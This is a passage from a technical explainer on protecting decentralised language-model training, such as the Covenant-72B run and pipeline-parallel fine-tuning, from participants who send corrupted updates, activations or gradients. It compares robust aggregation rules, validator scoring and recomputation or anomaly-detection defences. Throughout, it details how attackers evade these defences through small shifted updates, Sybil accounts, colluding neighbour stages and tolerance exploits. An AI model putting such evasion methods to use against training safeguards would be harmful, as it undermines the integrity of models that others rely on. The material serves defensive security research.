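Secrecy also protects an attacker who wants to damage the model. Suppose B contributes 100 instead of 0.25. It subtracts the secret 7 and sends 93. The server adds A's 6 and gets 99, so the average is 49.5 instead of −0.375. The result is clearly absurd, but B's message looks as random as A's, so the server can't tell which participant to remove.

The defences against bad updates mostly compare or test them individually. Secure aggregation would have left Covenant-72B's validator with no individual updates to score and the organisers with no basis for paying participants. The organisers instead let every participant read every update, which was reasonable because the training text was public.

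One compromise is to show individual updates only to the validator. Other participants could then see only the average, but the validator could try to reconstruct text from the updates, as the server does in the inversion attacks, so everyone would have to trust it with their text.

Participants could also attach a zero-knowledge proof that their hidden update is below a certain size. This would catch an update of 100. It would not catch an update of −0.25 in place of 0.25, which is the same size but pushes the model in the wrong direction.

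With differential privacy, updates can still be inspected if participants add the noise themselves. But each participant must then add the full amount, because no masks hide the individual updates, and the noise makes small manipulations harder to detect.

Another compromise is to mask updates within small groups and compare the groups' totals. With 20 participants in four groups of five, each update is hidden among five. If one attacker makes a group's total look wrong, the organisers can reject that total, but they also lose four honest updates. Four attackers, one in each group, would corrupt every total.

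## How can one bad update be kept out of an average?

Suppose five participants train copies of the same model, and the organisers average their updates to one weight. Four honest participants send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 1.0. The fifth sends −96, which changes the average to −18.4 and moves that weight in the shared model far in the wrong direction.

The attacker can set the average to any exact value. To get −18.4, it multiplies −18.4 by five, which gives −92, then subtracts the honest total of 4.0 and sends −96. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single participant can do this to any weighted sum that gives its update a nonzero weight. Hitting an exact target requires knowing the other updates, but any very large number will spoil the model.

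The simplest protection is to cap the size of every update at the median size. In the example the sizes are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 96, so the median is 1.0. The cap turns 1.1 into 1.0 and −96 into −1.0, and the new average is 0.58. The model moves in the right direction, but at only a little over half the proper speed, because the bad update still pulls the average down.

### The Byzantine problem

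Researchers use the term "Byzantine" for participants who may send arbitrary updates. It comes from a 1982 thought experiment by Leslie Lamport and colleagues, in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. In the machine-learning version, up to *f* of *n* participants may be Byzantine, through a fault or malice. These participants know the defence and every honest update, and they can work together. The others compute noisy estimates of the same gradient from different data, and an honest server combines all the updates.

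Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume they do because a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones, as *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) points out. No defence of this kind works once the bad participants are in the majority. If eleven participants send −1 and nine send 1, the server can't tell from the numbers which group is honest.

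### Rules that replace the average

The server can take the median of the updates to each weight separately, which gives 1.0 in the example. It can also use a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.97. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proved that both rules can work with any share of bad participants below one half. Noise in the honest updates lowers this limit for the median, and the trimmed mean requires the organisers to know an upper limit on the bad share in advance.

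In one test, 40 machines learned to recognise handwritten digits, but two of them trained on wrong labels, with each 0 labelled as 9, each 1 as 8, and so on. Their updates were moderate in size, yet they cut the model's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging. Accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each of *m* machines has *n* examples and a share α of the machines is bad, Yin and colleagues showed that no method can push the error below roughly

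(1/√*n*) × (α + 1/√*m*).

With 20 machines, the second term in the bracket is 0.22, so a bad share of 10% raises the error by about half. With 2,000 machines, that term falls to 0.02, but the attackers still add 0.1. Recruiting more participants therefore eventually stops helping unless the bad share also falls.

Another approach is to pick one update that lies close to the rest. The server could choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can defeat this rule. Suppose a sixth participant joins the example and sends −18.4, the average of the other five. The average of all six is then also −18.4. The server would choose that update, because the average of a set of numbers has the smallest total squared distance to them.

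Blanchard and colleagues' rule, called Krum, avoids this by scoring each update on the sum of its squared distances to only its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. The server then uses the update with the lowest score. With five participants and one attacker, each update is compared with two neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0² + 0.1² = 0.01 and −96 scores nearly 19,000, so the server uses 1.0. The guarantee requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2, so with 20 participants it holds for up to eight attackers.

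With 20 participants, Krum uses one update and discards the work behind the other 19, although the server can repeat the selection to keep several. The proof also requires the honest updates to agree closely. With one attacker among the 20, the typical error in an honest update must be below about 15% of the size of the true gradient, and with eight attackers the limit falls to 3.5%. Participants can reduce the error by computing each update from more text.

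*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposed centred clipping. The server subtracts the previous round's combined update from each new update, shortens any difference that exceeds a fixed radius, and adds the average difference to the previous combined update. Suppose the previous combined update was 0.8 and the radius is 0.5. The honest differences of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 are unchanged, and the attacker's difference of −96.8 becomes −0.5. The average difference is 0.06, so the new combined update is 0.86. A smaller radius would limit the attacker further, but would also hold back honest updates when the gradient changes quickly.

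| Rule | Result in the example | Bad participants tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −18.4 | None |
| Median | 1.0 | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | Fewer than half, with a known upper limit |
| Krum | 1.0 | Up to 8 of 20 |
| Centred clipping | 0.86 | Up to 10% in the proof |

The 10% limit comes from the proof, and Karimireddy and colleagues expect that a better proof could raise it. Their experiments used 20% attackers, except for one attack, where they used 44%.

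One pass of centred clipping needs only the sum of the shortened differences, so Karimireddy and colleagues describe it as compatible with secure aggregation, where nobody sees individual updates. But a hostile participant would not shorten its own difference, so each participant would have to prove that it had shortened its own.

### Bad updates that look normal

All these rules assume that bad updates lie far from honest ones. If three honest participants send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and two attackers both send 0.8, the median is 0.8, and Krum also selects 0.8. The server can't reject that value as abnormal, because an honest participant sent it too. The plain average, 0.92, is closer to the honest average of 1.0.

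Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an attacker can get harmful updates past defences such as the trimmed mean and Krum without seeing anyone else's update. When everyone trains on similar data, the attacker can use its own machines to estimate how much updates normally vary, then have them all send the same slightly shifted update. In a test with 51 machines, a small image model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% bad machines, it lost 28% of that accuracy under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum.

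Plain averaging did best because the many honest updates diluted the small shift. It still isn't safe, because the attacker could send a huge value from one machine and the small shift from its other machines.

The median can also point in the wrong direction when the honest updates fall on both sides of zero. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, even though most participants are honest.

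A small shift does little harm in one round, but an attacker can repeat it in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if a server evaluates each round separately, an error remains however long the training lasts. Their remedy is momentum, which means each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients. Honest participants' errors are random and mostly cancel over time, but a constant shift does not. Averaging over about 100 gradients cuts the spread of honest values roughly tenfold. In the example, the spread would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and two updates of 0.8 would stand out. In tests with an image model on 25 machines, momentum generally improved every rule. Under Baruch and colleagues' attack, centred clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without attackers.

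The proof assumes that the same participants are bad throughout. If different participants could be bad in each round, no method would be certain to reach the best model. An attacker who can leave and rejoin under a new name would therefore weaken a defence that relies on each participant's past behaviour.

### Honest updates that look wrong

Defences can also damage training when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on 16 machines. Half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and the remaining digits were rarer still. With the median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common digits, which made up 75% of the data, and so reached 75% accuracy. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

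Language has the same imbalance, since most words are rare. The gradient for a weight tied to a rare word is close to zero for participants whose text doesn't contain that word. If the word appears in the text of fewer than half of the participants in a round, the median will be close to zero and the model will learn little about the word. Very large batches reduce the problem because each participant sees more of the vocabulary.

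Bad updates are harder to identify if participants hold different kinds of text. An honest clinic training on Portuguese medical notes could look like an attacker to a group that trains on English web pages. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* states that robustness is impossible if there is no limit on how much honest participants' data may differ. This was less of a problem for the Covenant-72B run, because its organisers assigned everyone text from the same public collection.

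### Local steps and compression

Most of this research tests participants who exchange a gradient after every step. When participants take many local steps between exchanges, honest updates drift apart, which makes an attacker's update harder to detect. *FUSE* (2026) measured this on a small digit recogniser. When participants took five local steps instead of one, accuracy without an attack rose from 94.0% to 96.1%, but the lowest accuracy under any of seven attacks fell by about one percentage point. The paper's guarantees apply only to small numbers of local steps, and Covenant-72B's participants took 30.

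Two other papers extend defences to training in which participants take several local steps between exchanges. *Bant* (2025) tests updates with a trial loss, much as Covenant-72B's validator did, and its analysis shows that training slows in proportion to the number of local steps. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) considers attackers who alter the parameters that participants share after several local steps of LoRA fine-tuning.

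Tests on language models are still small. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) trained a 38-million-parameter model on simple stories, with seven honest participants and two attackers. The server combined the updates by finding the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The most effective reported attack raised the loss by 0.033 or 0.039, depending on the update rule, which increased perplexity by 3% to 4%.

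Compression makes some of the rules unusable. Each Covenant-72B participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, and the rest counted as zero. If the participants had chosen positions at random, an average of 0.3 out of 20 would have sent a value for a given weight. They chose their largest values, so their choices probably overlapped more. Even so, the median would be zero for every weight that fewer than half of them selected, and a trimmed mean would often discard the few values that arrived.

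With Krum, the server might choose the update of a participant who had done no work. Two updates that share no nonzero positions are always far apart, and an update of all zeros is closer to both of them than they are to each other.

Dolatabadi and colleagues note that pipeline stages pass their values onward instead of averaging them, so rules for combining updates do not apply to pipelines either.

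### How Covenant-72B screened its participants

Gauntlet, the scoring system for the Covenant-72B run, doesn't compare each participant's calculation with a prescribed one. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* explains that participants may improve on the standard method, for example by processing more text. A check that repeated the standard calculation and required an exact match would count such an improvement as an error.

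Each round ends with a short window for uploading updates, and the validator ignores any that arrive early or late. It then quickly checks many participants for missing updates, wrong formats and outdated copies of the model. To detect an outdated copy, it requests two values from each block of weights and estimates how many steps the participant is behind. A participant more than three steps behind fails the check. Every failure multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce that part to 24% of its earlier value.

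The main test takes more computing, so the validator runs it on only a few participants per round. It measures the loss of the shared model θ on a small sample of text D, applies a scaled-down version of the participant's update Δ, and measures the loss again:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

The score is positive if the update lowers the loss. The scaling factor β is smaller than the normal learning rate because a single update is noisier than the average of many, so a full step could raise the loss even if the update is useful.

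The validator uses this score to look for copying. In the two-weight model, participant A's update lowered the loss on A's own example by about 0.30 and raised it on B's by about 0.11. If B submitted a copy of that update, it would score −0.11 on B's assigned text and 0.30 on A's, and the validator would mark B down. In a real run, a good update lowers the loss on both samples, and the difference between the two scores is much smaller.

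The validator records only which sample improved more, as +1 or −1, and keeps a running average for each participant. Someone who ignores the assigned text should average about zero. But since the size of the difference doesn't matter, a participant might pass by copying most of an update and training briefly on its assigned text.

Loss scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a participant who does the same thing every time. In each round, the validator therefore ranks the participants it has tested and updates each one's running rating, much as chess ratings change after each game. It multiplies this rating by the participant's average from the copying test to get a final score. The next average includes the best-scoring participants' updates, weighted equally.

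A bad update can still enter the average before the rating falls. In the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validators tested five participants per round. If Covenant-72B's validator had also tested five per round, out of an average of 24 who submitted, each participant would have gone about five rounds, or nearly two hours, between tests. The quick checks in between would not catch a harmful update that arrived on time in the right format.

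The paper notes this weakness, using a single enormous update as its example. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the system rescaled every update to the same size before averaging, then used only the sign of each average and moved every weight by the same amount. After rescaling, the five updates in the opening example would become four of 1 and one of −1, which average 0.6, so the sign would be positive. Using signs limits the effect of large attacks, but when the honest average is close to zero, a small push can reverse a weight's entire step.

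For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to their median size. With 20 updates in the average, one participant then controls at most about a twentieth of it. Several attackers working together have more influence, because they can all push in the same direction while honest updates partly cancel one another. Suppose every update has size 1, and half of each honest update's size lies in a shared direction while the rest is random. Thirteen honest participants would then push 6.5 units in the shared direction, and seven attackers could cancel this, but only until the validator tested their updates and found that they raised the loss.

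### What the open runs show

The 1.2-billion-parameter model came close to the performance of one trained in the ordinary way on a similar amount of text. It scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, the same as the ordinary model. Its loss fell faster in the first half of training, and *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* suggests this was because the rewards led participants to process more text or tune their settings. The comparison is loose because the organisers could only estimate that training used between 100 and 200 billion tokens.

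Covenant-72B gives better evidence because of its size. The table compares its accuracy, as reported by Lidin and colleagues, with that of INTELLECT-1 and two models trained in data centres (K2 and Llama 2).

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2, 65 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion | INTELLECT-1, 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 44.8% |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 70.3% |
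| WinoGrande (who a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% | 63.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 32.7% |

These scores make it very unlikely that anyone seriously damaged the model. They can't rule out slight damage, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of differences in the training text. Late in the run, the loss stopped improving until Lidin and colleagues lowered the learning rate for combining updates. They do not link the plateau to interference, but slight, steady interference from an attacker might look similar.

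The run provides little evidence about resistance to deliberate attack, because Lidin and colleagues describe no test with planted attackers. The published figures don't show how many of the rejected updates were hostile, copied or just low quality. The participants also wanted payment, which may not motivate a saboteur.

### One person under many names

These rules tolerate bad updates from only a certain share of participants, so an attacker can try to exceed that share by registering many times, which is called a Sybil attack. Renting the hardware for a majority of a Covenant-72B round would cost around $500 an hour, but sending the same update from every account would be much cheaper. The separate text assignments are meant to prevent this duplication. Lidin and colleagues say that assignments could overlap, which weakens the test for accounts that receive similar text.

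Gauntlet's payment rule also discourages splitting work between accounts. It subtracts the lowest participant's score from everyone's, squares the results and pays in proportion to the squares. If ten GPUs under one account score 10 above the lowest, the square is 100. If they were split between ten accounts that each scored 1 above the lowest, the squares would add up to only 10. This example assumes that scores grow in proportion to computing power, which a rating based on rankings does not guarantee.

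Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering everyone in advance, perhaps with identification. This would work, but it would end anonymous participation. The organisers of Covenant-72B counted at least 70 participants, which they call a lower bound because an account can change hands. It is a lower bound on the number of people only if nobody held several accounts, which can't be determined from the records.

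### Dependence on the validator

Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, where several validators can score participants. Each validator must put tokens at risk, and the network combines their scores to set the payments. But in the version that *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* describes, only the validator with the most tokens at stake publishes the list of updates to average and the saved copies of the model. If that validator were dishonest or hacked, it could admit attackers and exclude honest participants. Participants who noticed and used a different list would fail the check for outdated copies, because their copies of the model would diverge from the validator's.

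Bittensor's validators may also copy one another's published scores. The proposed remedy, similar to the one in DICE, is to keep the scores secret for a time.

Participants can train without a central server. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), each participant collects updates from a random sample of others and combines them with a robust rule. This lets an attacker send different updates to different participants in the same round, which it can't do when everyone reads the same file. The method worked when up to 20% of participants were attackers, but only on small image tasks. Gauntlet's developers tried letting copies of the model differ but stopped because they couldn't tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from differences between copies.

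Evidence of actual cheating is scarce. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, Templar destroyed half of the participants' reward tokens during the 72-billion-parameter run. After the run it held a contest that paid only the top-ranked participant, who received about 5% of the tokens, or nothing if the organisers detected an exploit. The rule shows that the organisers expected people to game the contest, though not how many tried. It also lets the organisers decide what counts as cheating.

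## How can a single pipeline stage ruin the model?

As explained earlier, if machine 1 sends the activation −6 instead of 6, the output is −3 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 24.5. Machine 2 can't detect the false activation, because it never receives the input and has no second copy of the activation to compare with. It correctly multiplies the error of −7 by −6 and gets a weight gradient of 42 instead of −6. With a learning rate of 0.01, its weight, which the attacker doesn't hold, falls from 0.5 to 0.08. Even if machine 1 sends the correct 6 at the next step, the output is then 0.48 and the loss is about 6.2.

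### Why robust averaging fails between stages

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need several estimates of the same quantity. Data-parallel participants supply them, because A's gradient of −1 and B's gradient of 0.25 both estimate how to change the same weight. But an activation belongs to one piece of text, so activations for different texts don't estimate the same quantity. Suppose three copies of machine 1 receive the inputs 2, 1 and 3 and correctly send 6, 3 and 9. Replacing all three outputs with their median, 6, would give two of the three texts a wrong activation.

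If three copies of a stage processed the same text, the system could take a majority vote on their outputs, but three machines would then do the work of one. Lu and colleagues add that most initiators can afford only one pipeline, which leaves no copies to compare.

Pipelines are exposed for two more reasons. First, each stage depends entirely on the one before it. If a stage receives a list of zeros, it can't check whether they are correct, so it computes with them and passes on the result. Second, an attacker gets many more chances to interfere. A six-stage pipeline has five boundaries and sends values across each one in both directions, making ten messages for every batch of text, whereas a data-parallel participant sends only one update per round.

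Robust rules can still protect the step where copies of one stage average their weight gradients, but they may flag the wrong machine. Machine 2's gradient of 42 would look like an attack even though machine 2 was honest.

### Flipped signs and random numbers

Lu and colleagues tested two crude attacks, which Ersoy and colleagues describe as the first on pipeline parallelism. In the forward attack, the malicious stage reverses the sign of every activation it sends. In the backward attack, it replaces the activation gradient with random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the toy example, machine 2 should send back −0.5 but might send 1.3. Machine 1 would then compute a weight gradient of 2.6 instead of −1 and move its weight in the wrong direction.

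The team fine-tuned public OPT, GPT-2 and Bloom models with roughly 350 million to 7 billion parameters, splitting each across six machines with mixed GPU types. The text came from Wikipedia, arXiv abstracts and web pages. The attacker tampered with one stage in a fixed share of the training steps, called the attack rate. The stage could change from step to step, but was never the first or last. The table gives the perplexity of two models after training.

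| Model and text | No attack | Forward, rate 0.3 | Forward, rate 0.7 | Backward, rate 0.3 | Backward, rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, Wikipedia | 29.77 | 24.82 | 52.37 | 27.73 | 2,128.31 |
| OPT-350M, arXiv | 22.61 | 20.90 | 1,383.81 | 56.14 | 1,384.22 |
| OPT-350M, web pages | 41.38 | 38.30 | 3,578.41 | 355.31 | 3,584.42 |
| GPT2-1.5B, Wikipedia | 40.05 | 56.43 | 2,503.65 | 25.45 | 788.40 |
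| GPT2-1.5B, arXiv | 35.34 | 28.89 | 843.38 | 23.42 | 275.40 |
| GPT2-1.5B, web pages | 53.41 | 988.80 | 3,226.01 | 104.87 | 2,064.69 |

Perplexity measures how many equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. For OPT-350M on arXiv abstracts, the forward attack at a rate of 0.7 raised perplexity from about 23 to about 1,384. In every result at 0.7, perplexity was between 1.8 and 87 times as high as without an attack. The ICML version of the paper states that perplexity rises by a factor of more than 200 at this rate, but none of its published figures comes close to that.

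On arXiv abstracts, OPT-350M had almost the same perplexity after either attack, and the same was true on web pages. This is unlikely to be a coincidence because the attacks are so different. A plausible explanation is that both models ended up ignoring the context and predicting tokens by how common they are.

### Why mild attacks seemed to help

At an attack rate of 0.3, the attacked model had a lower (better) perplexity than the clean one in seven of the twelve comparisons. For example, GPT2-1.5B had a perplexity of 25.45 on Wikipedia text when it received random gradients in 30% of its training steps, compared with 40.05 for the clean model.

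Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, where a model trained for too long memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. The usual remedy is dropout, which sets some values to zero at random during training. They had turned dropout off because their defence compares two copies of the same layers, and random zeros would make their results differ. Occasional false values may have reduced overfitting in the way dropout normally does.

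If this explanation is right, the clean models were a poor baseline, and the results at 0.3 don't show that mild attacks are harmless. A clean run that stopped earlier would have tested the explanation, but the paper doesn't report one. It also gives one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

The toy example shows why the damage can grow so sharply as the attack rate rises. Suppose machine 1 always receives the input 2, flips its activation in a share *r* of the steps, and never changes its weight. Machine 2 keeps training until it finds the weight with the lowest average loss, which is

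*w* = (2/3) × (1 − 2*r*).

Without an attack, the weight is 0.667, which turns an activation of 6 into the target, 4. At an attack rate of 0.3, the weight falls to 0.267 and an honest activation gives 1.6, which is too small but has the right sign. At 0.5, the weight is zero, so machine 2's output no longer depends on the activation. At 0.7, most activations are flipped, so the weight is −0.267 and an honest activation gives −1.6.

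### Why false activations usually do more harm

Dolatabadi and colleagues ran a broader set of attacks on a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 16 stages and eight copies of each. Two of the eight copies were malicious, and a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. Without an attack, the loss after 5,000 steps was 3.82. The table shows the loss under four attacks with no defence in place.

| False values sent | In activations | In activation gradients |
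|---|---|---|
| Every sign flipped | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| 1% of signs flipped at random | 4.67 | 3.98 |
| Random numbers | 7.78 | 9.60 |
| All zeros | 11.76 | 3.94 |

A false activation passes through all the later stages and changes the loss, so it distorts the gradients of every stage in the backward pass, whereas a false activation gradient reaches only the earlier stages. Activations also have far larger values than activation gradients, so they can be changed by larger amounts.

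Random numbers were the exception, probably because numbers with a standard deviation of 1 swamp the tiny real gradients. Flipping every activation's sign did less damage than flipping 1% of them at random. Later layers may partly adapt to a complete flip, because it keeps all the information and follows a pattern, but they can't predict random flips. Complete flips also did much less harm here than at the higher attack rates in Lu and colleagues' tests, where the pipeline had no honest copies of the attacked stage to process the rest of the text.

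### Repeating a neighbour's work

Lu and colleagues' defence makes each stage check the one before it. They borrowed the idea from Bamboo, which keeps spare copies of layers in case a machine fails.

Four machines are enough to show how the defence works. Machines 1 and 2 keep their weights of 3 and 0.5, and machines 3 and 4 have weights of 4 and 0.25. With an input of 2, the activations are 6, 3 and 12, and the output is still 3. Machine 2 is the attacker.

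Each machine holds its own layers and a copy of its predecessor's, which together are called a duplicated block. Machine 3 therefore has its own weight, 4, and a copy of machine 2's weight, 0.5. Machine 2 must send both its input and its output. If it sends 6 and −3, machine 3 multiplies 6 by 0.5, gets 3 instead of −3, and raises an alert.

Machine 2 could also misreport its input. If it sends −6 as its input and −3 as its output, the two numbers agree. To catch this, each machine also sends its output two places ahead through a link called a jumping connection. Machine 3 receives the 6 directly from machine 1 and can detect that machine 2's −6 is false.

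An alert doesn't identify the attacker. Machine 2 may have tampered with its output, machine 3 may have raised a false alarm, or machine 1 may have sent different numbers to the other two. Lu and colleagues rule out the last case by replacing the direct links with a trusted central server. Each machine uploads its output once, and the server passes the same numbers to the next two machines, so only machines 2 and 3 remain under suspicion.

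The server skips machines 2 and 3 for that step and sends machine 1's output straight to machine 4. A language model can tolerate this because each layer adds a correction to the activation it receives, so skipping a layer only leaves out its correction. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) introduced a similar technique for image recognition that bypasses a random subset of layers in each small batch during training and uses the full network afterwards. Lu and colleagues' version is coarser because it removes two neighbouring stages out of six at once.

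Skipping also stops some layers from learning. Each layer has to stay identical to its copy, but the skipped machines can't update the layers they hold. Machine 1 has to leave its layers unchanged because their copy is on machine 2, and machine 4 leaves its copy of machine 3's layers unchanged for the same reason. Three stages learn nothing from an attacked step, which is half of a six-stage pipeline. The checks in the backward pass work the same way in the opposite direction.

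### What the defence achieved

Lu and colleagues tested the defence against the forward attack at a rate of 0.5. The last column of the table gives the perplexity of the unprotected model divided by that of the protected one.

| Model and text | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack with defence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, arXiv | 22.61 | 601.92 | 19.31 | 31 times |
| OPT-350M, web pages | 41.38 | 3,563.56 | 34.85 | 102 times |
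| Bloom-560M, arXiv | 67.15 | 1,682.94 | 22.54 | 75 times |
| Bloom-560M, web pages | 122.25 | 3,984.84 | 61.65 | 65 times |
| GPT2-1.5B, arXiv | 35.34 | 185.11 | 19.12 | 10 times |
| GPT2-1.5B, web pages | 53.41 | 2,435.17 | 36.56 | 67 times |
| Bloom-7B, arXiv | 59.06 | 818.43 | 27.91 | 29 times |
| Bloom-7B, web pages | 102.94 | 3,077.24 | 52.62 | 58 times |

The ICML version gives the largest improvement as 74.6 times, but that is the maximum only for arXiv text. The 2023 preprint has the same results and gives the correct maximum of about 102 times.

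The comparison with clean training is more informative, because large improvements over a collapsed model are easy to get. All eight protected models did better than the clean ones, and Bloom-560M reached a third of the clean perplexity on arXiv text. Lu and colleagues again attribute this to overfitting in the clean models, which they say skipping layers reduced in the way dropout would. The defence clearly prevented a collapse, but the clean models were too weak a baseline to show whether skipping stages would harm a well-tuned run.

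The team also compared skipping with a version that uses the same detection method but restarts the affected step. Skipping gave a lower training loss at most points. If an attacker tampers with half of all steps, restarting takes two attempts on average for each useful step, and if the attacker tampers with 70% of them, it takes more than three. If an attacker tampered with every step, a restarting system would make no progress, while skipping would still train some of the layers.

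The tests favoured skipping in one respect, because the attacked stage could change. A real participant would usually stay at one stage, so the same three stages would miss every attacked step. Under constant attack, those three would never learn anything.

### Does it detect every attack?

Lu and colleagues claim a "100% detection strategy" in their abstract. They did not measure a detection rate, because they regard the logic of the checks as proof. That logic is sound if only one stage is dishonest, the server and the end stages are trustworthy, and repeating a calculation gives exactly the same result.

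Two dishonest neighbouring machines can defeat this check. If machine 2 sends −3 instead of 3 and machine 3 raises no alert, machine 3 sends −12, which matches machine 4's own calculation. The jumping connection doesn't help, because −3 is what machine 2 sent.

If two dishonest participants are placed at random among *m* middle stages, the chance that they are neighbours is 2/*m*. This is 50% in a six-stage pipeline, which has four middle stages, and about 14% in a sixteen-stage one, which has fourteen. Both participants may belong to one person running a Sybil attack. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that an attacker could keep rejoining under new names to steal the weights of every stage. An attacker could also keep rejoining until two of its machines were neighbours.

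The system that inspired the defence has a similar weakness. *Bamboo* (2022), the preprint describing it, explains that a copy on a neighbouring machine is useless if both machines disappear together. Bamboo reduces this risk by placing neighbours in different zones of the cloud provider. An open run would have to give neighbouring stages to different owners, which is hard when the machines' ownership is unknown.

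Exact recomputation is also difficult, because different GPUs can round the same calculation slightly differently. The check would then need a tolerance, which would let an attacker make small changes undetected. If machine 3 accepted anything within 1% of its own result, machine 2 could send 2.97 instead of 3 every time. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* describes an open pipeline system whose validators repeat part of a participant's work and compare the results by cosine similarity, which allows for small differences.

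A dishonest stage can also raise false alerts. If machine 3 reports an error at every step, the server skips both it and the innocent machine 2 each time. The initiator could move machines to different positions and see which ones keep appearing among the suspects, but Lu and colleagues don't include such a step. Their skipping rule also doesn't work when the last stage raises the alert, because that stage computes the loss. Since they assume the last stage is honest, the server could skip only the stage before it.

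The defence may catch some attacks that its designers didn't test. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker changes its own weights and computes honestly with them. The two machines' results will stop matching if the next machine updates its copy of those weights independently, but not if the attacker supplies the updated copy. Lu and colleagues require the two copies to stay identical but don't specify how.

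### What the repeated work costs

In Lu and colleagues' method, each stage repeats its predecessor's calculations as well as doing its own. Dolatabadi and colleagues, who assume that separate machines do the repeating, estimate that duplicating all the work halves training speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second. The lower figure is exactly half the higher one, so it appears to have been calculated rather than measured.

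*Bamboo* measured that repeating a neighbour's forward and backward passes made each BERT training step 71.5% longer, which cuts the speed to about 58% of normal. Repeating only the forward pass added about 20%, because machines could do much of the extra work while they would otherwise have been waiting. Bamboo uses this faster version and repeats the backward pass only after a failure. A system that has to check activation gradients at every step can't postpone the backward pass.

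The repeated layers also take up memory. Bamboo needed about 1.5 times as much GPU memory as an ordinary pipeline, even after moving some data off the GPUs.

Traffic also increases. Bamboo keeps a copy of each machine's layers on the machine before it, so the repeated forward pass needs no extra messages. Lu and colleagues put the copy on the machine after it, which is a natural place for a checker but requires sending activations to two machines. With the 8.6-billion-parameter model and home connection described earlier, downloading two sets of uncompressed activations would take 6.7 seconds per passage instead of 3.4. The central server would have to handle every stage's traffic.

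Duplicated layers also make the model easier to steal. Each participant holds the weights of two stages, so an attacker could collect the whole model by occupying every second position in the pipeline.

Checking a random sample of the work would take less computation. IOTA's validators each follow a randomly chosen participant, who doesn't know when a validator is watching. A validator would also notice false values that a dishonest neighbour had let through, provided that it was independent of both participants. But a validator may take time to reach the attacker, and Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling because some attacks can damage training within a few steps.

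## Can tampering between stages be spotted without repeating the work?

Repeating a stage's calculation shows whether its output is correct, and Lu and colleagues claim that their duplicated layers catch every attack this way. SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues developed at Pluralis Research, checks only whether the output looks normal. If machine 1 usually sends activations near 6 and suddenly sends −60, a checker can flag the change without knowing the input or the weight. This takes very little computing, but it can miss a wrong value that looks ordinary or flag an honest machine whose output is unusual.

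Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages. Every activation and activation gradient passes through a verifier, which compares it with a running record of what the same stage has sent before.

### How a verifier raises an alarm

The record is a moving average. For a stage with *d* copies that send the activations *h*₁ to *h*_d at step *t*, the verifier computes

*m*_t = β · *m*_(t−1) + (1 − β) · (*h*₁ + … + *h*_d)/*d*.

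The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. The main experiments kept separate averages for activations and activation gradients, with β set to 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. If β is 0.9, the old average is 6 and the copies' new activations average 7, the new average is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 7 = 6.1.

Activations for different texts should differ, so the verifier never uses the average in place of an activation. It only measures how far each new signal lies from the average of the earlier steps, in four ways:

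- the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between matching numbers in the two lists
- the normalised Euclidean distance, which is the average squared gap after rescaling both lists to the same mean and spread
- the sign flip ratio, which is the share of positions where one number is positive and the other negative
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares how the values in the two lists are distributed, viewed along random directions.

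Each measure has its own alarm threshold, which depends on how much honest signals have varied. Let Γ be the new signal's distance, and let *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ be the values that 25%, 50% and 75% of the distances in the last 100 steps fell below. The verifier flags the machine if

|Γ − *q*₂| ≥ *k* · (*q*₃ − *q*₁).

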